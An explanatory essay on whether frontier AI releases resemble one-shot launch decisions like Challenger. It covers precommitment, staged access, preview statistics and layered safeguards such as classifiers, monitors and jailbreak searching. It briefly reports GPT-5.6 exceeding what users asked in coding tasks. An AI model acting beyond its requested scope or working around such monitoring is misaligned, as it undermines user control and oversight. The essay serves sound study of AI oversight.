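# Whether Frontier AI Release Decisions Resemble One-Shot Launch Decisions

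## What a one-shot decision is and why it favours rules made in advance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, someone has to decide who may use it, when, and with what safeguards, usually while competitors are close behind and the test results are open to dispute. Some people who worry about these models want companies to settle part of that decision beforehand by making if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model shows this dangerous capability, then we will add these safeguards or stop". An if-then commitment is a kind of precommitment, which means binding yourself now to a rule for a later decision because you expect your judgment to be worse when the time comes.

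Advocates of precommitment often point to spaceflight, where managers eager to launch have overridden warnings and astronauts have died. The usual example is the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. How far this history applies to AI companies depends on how closely releasing a model resembles launching a rocket. A launch is close to a one-shot decision, a single all-or-nothing choice whose result nobody can undo or learn from in time. An AI company, however, can open a model to a few users, watch what happens, and then change or withdraw it.

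### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA had planned to launch Challenger on 22 January and postponed the flight three times. On 27 January the crew were in their seats when a faulty hatch handle held up the countdown. By the time the ground crew had fixed it, the crosswind on the runway for an emergency return was over the limit, and managers called off the attempt. They rescheduled for the next morning. The forecast was clear skies and an overnight temperature in the low twenties Fahrenheit, around −5°C.

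The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, later reconstructed the hours that followed. The forecast alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas. Cold rubber is stiff, so a cold ring moves more slowly into the gap it has to close. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest launch so far had taken place a year earlier, with the rings at an estimated 53°F (12°C), and more soot had blown past the first ring on that flight than on any other.

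In a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon of the next day. A larger conference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol in Utah with Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the NASA centre that managed the boosters. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings colder than 53°F.

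The Marshall managers disliked this, and their objections had some merit. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not cleanly separate the good flights from the bad ones. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones, and that with a 53-degree limit NASA might not fly until April. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

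Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said that the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching at any point. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol rejoined the call, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launch.

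Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The air temperature was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the argument. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

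Lund's explanation of his change of mind is probably the most useful testimony for anybody thinking about rules. Thiokol was used to showing Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the joint would fail. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had switched sides. Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight, and the Commission thought that NASA was in effect asking Rockwell to prove the opposite. (The ice played no part in the accident.)

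The Commission questioned everyone who had a key role and found no sign of outside pressure to launch that day. It did find that NASA was working to a schedule it could not meet. The agency was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, nine flights in 1985 had already strained it, and commitments to paying customers required it to launch on time.

### Go fever and the argument for precommitment

Go fever is a team's growing determination to proceed with a launch, which leads it to discount warnings. The phrase dates from the aftermath of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, and AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) applies it to the Challenger decision. Go fever arises partly because people are reluctant to abandon something that has already taken a lot of time and money, and partly because nobody wants to look like the one team member who is not committed.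 The NASA historian John Uri told the Concord Monitor (2026) that factors common to spaceflight accidents include schedule pressure, acceptance of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, and a hierarchy in which people find it hard to speak up.

If go fever is real, it gives a team a reason to distrust its own future judgment. The argument for precommitment runs roughly as follows:

1. Pressure to proceed distorts judgment in a known direction. People under it underrate the danger, and they rarely become too cautious.
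2. The distortion is worst at the moment of decision, when the schedule, the customer and the effort already spent all weigh on the same few people.
3. People who write a rule earlier are not yet under that pressure, so their judgment is sounder, and the rule carries it forward to the day.
4. A wrong "go" costs much more than the wrong "holds" that a rigid rule will sometimes produce.

The people responsible should therefore set the conditions for stopping in advance, and follow them on the day even if the conditions then seem too strict.

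The events of 27 and 28 January are an unusually direct test of the claim that rules made in advance escape the pressure, because NASA faced several risks within a day and had different kinds of rule for them. The crosswind limit was firm, and when the wind exceeded it, NASA stood down despite three earlier postponements. There was no temperature limit for the booster joints, so the engineers had to argue for one late at night against people who wanted to fly, and they lost. The weather limit for the area where ships would recover the spent boosters was advisory and required only a discussion. Conditions were outside it, so Mulloy raised the matter with the Shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, who decided to go ahead.

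Marshall had imposed a formal constraint on launching in the summer of 1985, after O-ring damage on an earlier flight. Mulloy had the power to waive it, and did so for six launches in a row without Aldrich or the launch director knowing.

The comparison is limited evidence, because this is one accident and wind speed is much easier to measure than the behaviour of a seal in the cold. But it does suggest that writing a rule early is not enough if the people under pressure can waive it by themselves. The Commission similarly found that NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider a constraint and any waiver of it. It also thought the agency might have coped with the schedule pressure if it had kept the exacting procedures of the Apollo years.

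The sociologist Diane Vaughan reads the same record differently, which creates a problem for the argument. According to Columbia Magazine, Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules, but found an organisation that consistently followed a clear decision-making structure. NASA had come to see the O-ring trouble as an acceptable risk, and on the night the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers otherwise. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, treats the launch as a mistake produced by the organisation's normal way of working. If Vaughan is right, the distortion began before that night. A rule written by the same people six months earlier might have contained the same error, and following it faithfully would then have made things worse. The case for precommitment therefore depends on the rule-writers being better placed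 than the decision-makers, for example because they decide earlier, have less to gain from the launch, or have better data.

A standing rule always causes more delay than the single case that makes it look wise in hindsight. Waiting until the afternoon would have delayed the launch by a few hours, but Mulloy was worried about a rule that would have applied to every cold morning from then on, including the many on which the seals might have held. The extra delay hardly matters for the Shuttle, because a wrong launch could kill the whole crew and destroy the vehicle. Whether it matters for an AI model depends on how bad a wrong release would be and how much of the damage the developer could still prevent afterwards.

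### What makes a launch one-shot

Five properties of a launch make the argument for advance rules strong:

- There is one moment. Once the boosters ignite, the vehicle is going, and any doubts that people had a minute earlier no longer help.
- It is all or nothing. NASA could not expose a hundredth of the crew to a hundredth of the flight and then decide whether to continue.
- It gives no partial evidence. Engineers had no readings of the O-rings during flight and could inspect them only after the boosters came back. According to the Commission, no flight controller saw any sign of trouble before the signal disappeared.
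- Nobody can undo it. While the boosters were burning there was no abort that the crew could survive. NASA had studied ways of saving the crew or the orbiter in that phase many times between 1973 and 1983, and, as the Commission reports, it passed over the options for the larger crews because they were complex, expensive and of limited use.
- There are few repetitions. The Shuttle had flown 24 times. A vehicle with a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster on each flight would get through 24 flights unharmed almost four times out of five, so a clean record of that length says little.

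These properties all remove the usual ways of correcting a mistake. In most situations, a person who decides badly under pressure finds out and changes course. With a launch, almost all of the correction has to happen before ignition, so the decision depends heavily on the state of mind of a few people the night before.

Even so, a launch differs from other decisions only in degree. It is better described as a long series of reversible steps with one irreversible step near the end. NASA could easily stop Challenger's last mission until the boosters lit, and it did postpone the flight, which was first scheduled for July 1985. The contractors had to certify their hardware in writing, three levels of NASA management then reviewed it, and another meeting took place a day before each planned launch. On the final morning, managers held the countdown so that ice on the pad could melt. The Shuttle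 was also meant to fly repeatedly, so NASA could in principle learn something from each flight about the next.

The crew died despite all those chances to stop. The readiness review paperwork was several inches thick but did not include the O-ring problem. Being able to reverse a step helps only if someone notices a reason to reverse it and their warning reaches someone willing to act.

### How a developer releases a frontier model

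A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model. Developers can give people access to a model in several ways. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model, often before the public has it. The company may then give access to selected partners, such as outside safety testers or a few customers. API access reaches more customers, who send requests over the internet through an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can change the model or cut a user off. Finally, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight and means the developer can no longer recall it.

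Companies often stage a release, going through some of these steps in order from the smallest group to the largest and deciding before each expansion whether to continue. They also skip steps, and some models never go beyond API access.

A staged release involves many more decisions than a launch. It reaches some people before others, it can produce evidence along the way, and the developer can reverse most of its steps. The developer therefore has two chances to get things right, first when it decides to release and again when it monitors the results. The argument for precommitment concerns the first chance, and its strength here depends on how good the second is.

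### A small decision model

A little arithmetic makes that dependence clearer. The model below is this reference's own illustration. The numbers are invented, and they are not estimates for any real release. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the AI model is dangerous.
- *L* is the loss if it is dangerous and nobody stops it.
- *B* is the benefit of releasing it.
- *d* is the chance that the developer notices the danger and acts on it.
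- *u* is the share of the harm that withdrawal cannot undo.

Suppose the AI model is in fact dangerous. With probability 1 − *d* nobody notices or nobody acts, and the whole loss *L* follows. With probability *d* the developer withdraws the model, and only the part *uL* remains. The average of the two is (1 − *d*)*L* + *duL*, which simplifies to

effective loss = *L* × [1 − *d*(1 − *u*)].

The expected loss from a release is *p* times this amount. Releasing is the right choice when the expected loss is smaller than *B*.

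Now let *L* = 100 and *B* = 2, and let the true chance of danger be 5%. Under pressure like that at Thiokol, the team judges the chance to be only 1%. The table shows three situations.

| Situation | *d* | *u* | Effective loss | True expected loss (*p* = 5%) | Expected loss as the team judges it (*p* = 1%) | Right choice | Team's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way back | 0 | n/a | 100 | 5.00 | 1.00 | Hold | Release |
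| Withdrawal works well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.19 | Release | Release |
| Pressure also weakens monitoring | 0.5 | 0.1 | 55 | 2.75 | 0.55 | Hold | Release |

If the release can't be reversed, the team makes the Challenger mistake. It releases the model, which brings a benefit of 2 and an expected loss of 5, so a rule that forced it to hold would save 3 on average.

When withdrawal works well, the team is just as wrong about the danger, but its error no longer leads it to the wrong decision. Releasing gains 1.05 on average, which a rule to hold would give up. Across twenty such releases, of which on average one is dangerous, the benefits total 40. The harm from the dangerous one is 100 if nobody can take it back and 19 if the developer usually can.

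There is no obvious reason why go fever should end on release day. The same people who wanted to ship the model may be slow to look for trouble, or slow to withdraw a product that customers have begun to rely on. In the third row, pressure cuts *d* from 0.9 to 0.5 and the expected loss rises to 2.75, so holding is right again and the case for a rule returns. A developer's ability to withdraw a model is a reason to do without rules only if the developer would use that ability under pressure.

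With these numbers, the case for a rule to hold disappears only when 5 × [1 − *d*(1 − *u*)] < 2, which means *d*(1 − *u*) must be greater than 0.6. If withdrawal leaves a tenth of the harm in place, the case disappears only if the developer catches and acts on more than two thirds of dangers. If withdrawal leaves more than 40% of the harm in place, the case remains even if the developer catches and acts on every danger (*d* = 1).

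A rule helps only when the team would otherwise release and should not, which happens here when the effective loss is between 40 and 200. Below 40, releasing is right even at the true probability of 5%. Above 200, the team would hold the release without a rule, even with a distorted estimate of 1%.

The model credits the developer with the full benefit even if it withdraws the AI model early, though the correction is small here, at most 0.09. It treats the decision as a single one, so nobody learns from one release how to judge the next, and it leaves out competitors. It also assumes that the same party receives *B* and bears *L*, whereas a company collects the revenue and much of the harm may fall on other people. Such a company might release too readily even with perfectly calm judgment, and a promise designed to correct its own future misjudgment would not solve that problem.

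Using a single value for each of *L*, *d* and *u* is probably the most serious simplification, because the worst dangers may well be the hardest to notice and to undo. Suppose that one danger in ten would cause ten times the loss of the others and that nobody could catch or reverse it. That danger alone adds an expected loss of 0.5% × 1,000 = 5, which makes holding the right choice again however well the developer handles the other nine. A good average record of catching problems is therefore weak evidence about the worst dangers.

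### When evidence is still to come

Holding a model back is usually not final, though the discussion so far has treated it as if it were. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop wilderness. Development is irreversible, but an owner who preserves the land today can still develop it later. When the future benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker may learn more about them, keeping the option open has a value of its own. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. An irreversible step should therefore clear a higher bar than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would set, and it can be right to wait even when waiting is costly.

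This extra amount is called quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action, and stresses that uncertainty and irreversibility create it only if there is also an opportunity to learn.

Suppose this time, still with invented numbers, that the chance of danger really is 1% and that a release cannot be undone. Releasing now is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so it beats never releasing. But if a few more weeks of tests would settle whether the model is dangerous, a developer who waits will release in 99 cases out of 100 and hold in the other, for an average of 1.98. Waiting is therefore the better choice unless the delay itself loses more than the 0.98 gained. If withdrawal works well (*d* = 0.9, *u* = 0.1), releasing now is already worth 1.81, and waiting adds only 0.17, because the developer can correct a mistake later.

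On the night of 27 January 1986, all the conditions for waiting held. Boisjoly told the conference that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber springs back. Thiokol and Marshall had both been testing the joint, and the day was going to get warmer. The managers had reason to wait for better evidence, but they took the lack of proof as grounds to launch.

The result is firm for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a dam or launch a Shuttle, but the tendency to hold back can fail when the decision-maker can choose how much to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but breaks down when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. It holds if information becomes more valuable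 as the decision-maker's flexibility increases. Deciding how many users to release a model to is a choice of how much to commit, so the simple version of the theorem does not automatically apply.

Releasing an AI model also differs from the wilderness case because the wilderness owner can learn while doing nothing, but a developer who simply waits will miss some of the evidence. A company can run some tests before anyone else has access, but other evidence comes only from use, since outsiders will try things that the company's testers did not think of. A small, reversible release may supply that evidence at modest risk. In that case, the reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry supports opening the model to a few people before opening it to everyone, provided that their use would reveal the dangers that matter.

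## Staged access and what it can reveal

What a staged release can reveal depends mostly on who the early users are and how much of their activity the developer can see. OpenAI used an early form of staged release in 2019 for its language model GPT-2.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 was weak by later standards and could write only a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. But in February 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and other harmful text, so it withheld the full model and published only a small version. Many academic researchers thought the fear overblown, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions. The last one followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2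 Model* (2019). The sizes below are counts of parameters, also called weights.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

These stages differed from the ones AI companies use now because OpenAI increased the size of the model at each stage, not the number of people with access. It released each version's weights to everyone at once, so it could not withdraw a version afterward. It could only decide whether to publish the next size.

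Between stages, OpenAI watched what people did with the published versions and let four research institutions study the full model privately. Cornell University examined whether readers believed its text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute explored how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise the model's output.

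By August, OpenAI had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had helped select the machine's samples. OpenAI thought a useful detector of machine-written text would have to be at least 99.9% accurate, and its research suggested that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. It had also spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. It planned to publish the full model in a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

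In November 2019, OpenAI reported that readers surveyed by Cornell researchers had rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI completed its staged release, partly to give the field an example of the process.

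OpenAI read similar evidence in opposite ways at the two stages. In August, comparing the model's text with a newspaper's made OpenAI "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November, the larger model's text was slightly more credible, but the gain over the previous size was small, and this made OpenAI more inclined to publish. Comparing the two sizes was reasonable, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and nobody could recall it. But the August plan had set no score that would count as too high, and a team that chooses its standard after seeing the data can usually find one that supports the step it has already planned.

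The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence too. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI could not log its use and would have had to recognize the model's text wherever it appeared. Suppose that one article in 100 is machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false.

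### The argument over what GPT-2 showed

In March 2025 OpenAI reassessed the episode in a post about its approach to safety. It now favoured "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. OpenAI argued that AI arrives in many steps, and that people who expected one sudden leap had prepared for it by "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave its own caution over GPT-2 as the example.

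Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that the 2019 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said that no part of the release rested on expecting AI to arrive in a leap.

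The record mostly supports Brundage's account of the procedure. OpenAI published four versions over nine months, with findings in between, and stated what might lead it to change course. But it adopted the staged plan only in May, so the February decision looks more like plain withholding. The evidence on motive is the testimony of one well-placed participant, who was also defending his own work.

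It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was too cautious. A precaution against a danger with a 5% chance of being real will look unnecessary 19 times out of 20, so the absence of a disaster does not show that the precaution was a mistake. It would be better to judge the delay by its drawbacks and by what OpenAI learned from it. The drawbacks seem to have been modest, given that other groups could build similar models. OpenAI learned a fair amount about credibility and detection, but little about actual misuse.

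Brundage's larger worry was the burden of proof. He read the post as requiring "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and otherwise continuing to ship. The burden was reversed in the same way for Thiokol's Bob Lund on the night before the Challenger launch. In a staged release, the developer faces this choice each time it considers widening access. It can require evidence of safety first, or go ahead unless somebody produces evidence of danger.

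Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. If the next model is very different, experience with the last one is a poor guide. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. This objection is strongest when the first stage is open to the public and weaker when it is limited to a few organisations the developer has vetted.

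### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose a small first stage of this kind in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much more capable than its predecessor, especially at hacking, that Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive computer security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

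According to the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's advance rules about which capabilities call for which safeguards, did not require this restriction. The company's decision was therefore stricter than its earlier rule, which is the opposite of what the theory of go fever predicts. One case can't refute the theory, but it shows that an advance rule can fail to cover a danger its writers did not foresee, and that a developer needs room to be more careful than the rule requires.

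Anthropic planned to launch new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and refine them there, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. This plan stages release across models, so that the safeguards are in public use before the capability they are meant to contain is released. When it later expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that general access would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

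General access came on 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class as Mythos Preview, instead of opening Mythos Preview itself. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. The existing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version.

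On Anthropic's account, the wider release therefore depended on the state of the safeguards rather than on a set number of weeks without an incident. That seems the right kind of condition for a model whose developer already knew about its dangers. But outsiders cannot easily check whether safeguards are "highly robust", and nine weeks could reflect either fast engineering or a loosened standard. The US government was evidently not satisfied, because later in June it barred foreigners from using the new models. Anthropic added further cybersecurity safeguards before the government lifted the ban.

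### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a shorter stage with more outside control. The company showed the model to the US government about a month before launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to stagger the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer.

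The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). They used the model through the API and through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which made close monitoring possible. As OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains, the checks work in layers:

1. The model's training leads it to refuse prohibited requests.
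2. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, check its output for signs of cyber or biological misuse as it writes.
3. In higher-risk cases the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold it if it breaks the rules.
4. Flagged activity can trigger a review of the whole account, which may show a pattern that no single conversation would.

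OpenAI wanted to learn whether these safeguards prevented misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. Outside experts kept trying to break them during the preview. Before the preview, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests.

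The public release came 13 days later, on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it followed further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and meetings between the company and officials. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not detail them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). On these accounts, expert testing influenced the wider release more than anything the 20 companies found in their work.

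OpenAI and a White House official gave conflicting accounts of who made the decision. OpenAI said it had received a green light. The official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies, since an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. The government had announced a process for assessing new models but had not finished writing the standards. So OpenAI and the government had to settle what would count as good enough during the staged release, while OpenAI's customers waited.

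### What a clean preview rules out

Suppose that a preview ends without a serious incident. If each conversation independently has a chance *r* of producing one, the probability of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which so clean a record would still turn up 5% of the time, so (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r* when *r* is small,

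*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, if no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For the 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger, none of which was lost, the bound is about 12%, so the record was compatible with losing roughly one flight in eight. An AI preview gives a much lower bound because it includes far more trials, but the model may then have a billion conversations, so even a rare failure could occur many times.

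| Conversations in preview, no incidents | 95% upper bound on the rate | Incidents in a billion conversations at that rate | Chance of having seen a harm that occurs once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95% |

The last column shows how easily a preview misses rare harms. A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 1 − *e*^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5% chance of appearing in a preview of a million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion. A developer can probably tolerate 100 offensive answers, but 100 cases of serious help with an attack on a hospital's computers would be a disaster, and the preview would most likely have given no hint of it.

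The rule also assumes that the developer notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only one in ten, the bound rises to 30/*n*. The conversations must also be independent, and those from a few large customers are not. Suppose that the 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview each had 1,000 people holding ten conversations a day for 13 days (invented numbers). That makes 2.6 million conversations and an upper bound of about 1.2 incidents per million. But if incidents depend on the customer, for instance on how a company connects the model to its other software, then the relevant *n* is closer to 20. With no incidents at any of the 20 companies, the upper bound is then about one customer in seven.

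Developers can now estimate some of what staged access reveals without any new users. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had the strongest version of GPT-5.6 rewrite the final answer in each, and used software to label the results. It forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy, and that the rate of prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. To check the method, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 through the same simulation and compared the results with that model's real record. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer kinds of content.

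A problem that occurs 8.6 times in 100,000 answers would show up about 86 times in a million answers, so a preview and a simulation can both measure it well. Both are poor at finding rare, serious cases. The simulation replays what people asked an older model, so it also can't include requests that people will make only after they learn what the new one can do.

### Why vetted users reveal little about malicious ones

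Larger numbers help only if the later users resemble the early ones. Suppose one public conversation in 10,000 comes from someone trying to break into a computer system, and one in 100 of those attempts gets past the safeguards. Successful misuse then occurs once in a million conversations, or 1,000 times in a billion. A preview limited to companies that the developer and the government have approved by name may include no such people. If so, it will show no such misuse whether it runs for a week or a year, and the 3/*n* bound will be correct only for approved companies.

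This is hard to avoid because the vetting that makes the stage safe also excludes the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to learn about. Hired attackers can partly substitute for them by showing how hard the safeguards are to break, but they can't show how many members of the public will try, how long they will persist, or what methods they will find that the professionals missed. The GPT-2 release, by contrast, reached everyone, including malicious users, but OpenAI had no logs of what they did and no way to stop them.

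A developer could instead open the model to a small random sample of the public and keep full logs. The sample would include some malicious users, so it would reveal more than access limited to approved companies. It would also be riskier, and the harm need not shrink in proportion to the number of users, because one capable attacker in the sample can do as much damage as they could if everyone had access.

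Vetted users are much better at revealing problems that arise without bad intent, such as misbehaviour by the model itself or safeguards that block legitimate work. OpenAI found in tests that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks more often than its predecessor, though still at a low rate. Ordinary programmers would eventually run into that.

A restricted stage can also be useful even if it reveals nothing. The companies in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The benefit depends on how long the stage lasts and how quickly the partners repair what they find, which an incident count doesn't measure.

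### Looking at the results again and again

Anyone running a staged release will check the results more than once, which raises the risk of a false finding, as it does in clinical trials. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly show an effect 5% of the time. If researchers test five times as the data accumulate, and stop as soon as the result looks significant, the error rate rises to about 14%. Trial protocols therefore fix the number of looks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each. With five evenly spaced looks, a threshold of about 1.6% each time brings the overall error rate back to 5%. Large trials often also give the interim results to an independent committee, so that the people who hope for success do not decide when to stop.

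In a staged release, it is a mistake to widen access as soon as results look good. Suppose that a model causes an average of one serious incident per 100,000 conversations, that the preview handles 100,000 conversations a week, and that this incident rate would be unacceptable. The chance of a clean week, meaning one with no serious incidents, is *e*^(−1), or 37%. A team that widens access after its first clean week has a 90% chance of doing so within five weeks, although the model is no safer at the end than at the start. If the team had decided beforehand to wait for five clean weeks in a row, its chance of widening access after the first five weeks would be under 1%. The team would restart the count after each incident, but a preview that ran for long enough would eventually pass by luck, so the rule should also limit the number of attempts.

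Fixing the rule beforehand also means defining what counts as an incident. Otherwise someone can always explain away a bad week as a monitoring fault or a user who was only testing. The rule can make it easier to pause a rollout than to expand it, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a mistaken expansion. A single confirmed case of serious harm can be enough to pause at any time, while expansion has to wait for a scheduled review.

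A pause puts the people who decide on it at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* noted that every week in the 20-partner preview gave rivals a week to court the customers OpenAI wanted. At the start of the preview, OpenAI had said that it expected a broad release within weeks and that the government supported this unless the additional testing raised concerns. Wider access was therefore the default, and stopping it would have required a reason, which is the burden of proof that worried Brundage.

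Splitting one release into several stages lowers the stakes of each decision but creates more decisions that pressure can distort. Suppose a team under pressure dismisses a genuine warning three times in ten. If the same danger produces a warning at each of four enlargements of access, and the team judges it afresh every time, the chance that it dismisses all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If the same people dismiss it each time for the same reason, the chance stays close to 30%. If the danger becomes visible only among millions of users, the first three decisions provide no protection against it, and three stages without a warning will have made the team more confident by the fourth.

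## Withdrawing or changing a model after release

Some problems will get past every preview, and the developer then has to deal with a model that the public is already using. If it has kept the weights to itself, it can still change the model or switch it off, so it is tempting to conclude that API access is reversible. But withdrawing a model makes up for a bad release only if four things happen:

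1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone with the authority to act decides to do so.
3. The change removes the fault.
4. Most of the harm was still to come, or the company can repair what has already happened.

In the decision model from the first section, *d* is the chance that the developer catches the danger and acts on it. The first three steps together determine *d*, if we count a change that doesn't work as no change. The fourth step determines *u*, the share of the harm that withdrawal cannot undo.

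Because the first three steps must all succeed, *d* can be much lower than each step's chance of success. If each succeeds 90% of the time, *d* is about 0.73. With *u* at 0.1, *d*(1 − *u*) is then 0.66, just above the 0.6 at which a rule to hold stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. If each succeeds 85% of the time, *d*(1 − *u*) is 0.55 and the rule is worthwhile.

### The tools and the obstacles

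An early account of what a developer can do after release comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that borrows from the way computer security teams handle attacks. Their tools range from mild to drastic:

- The developer can block particular users, or keep access only for an approved list.
- It can cap the number of requests, users or applications.
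- It can weaken the model, for example by filtering its output or limiting how far it acts on its own.
- It can forbid certain uses, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- It can shut the model down, for a while or for good.

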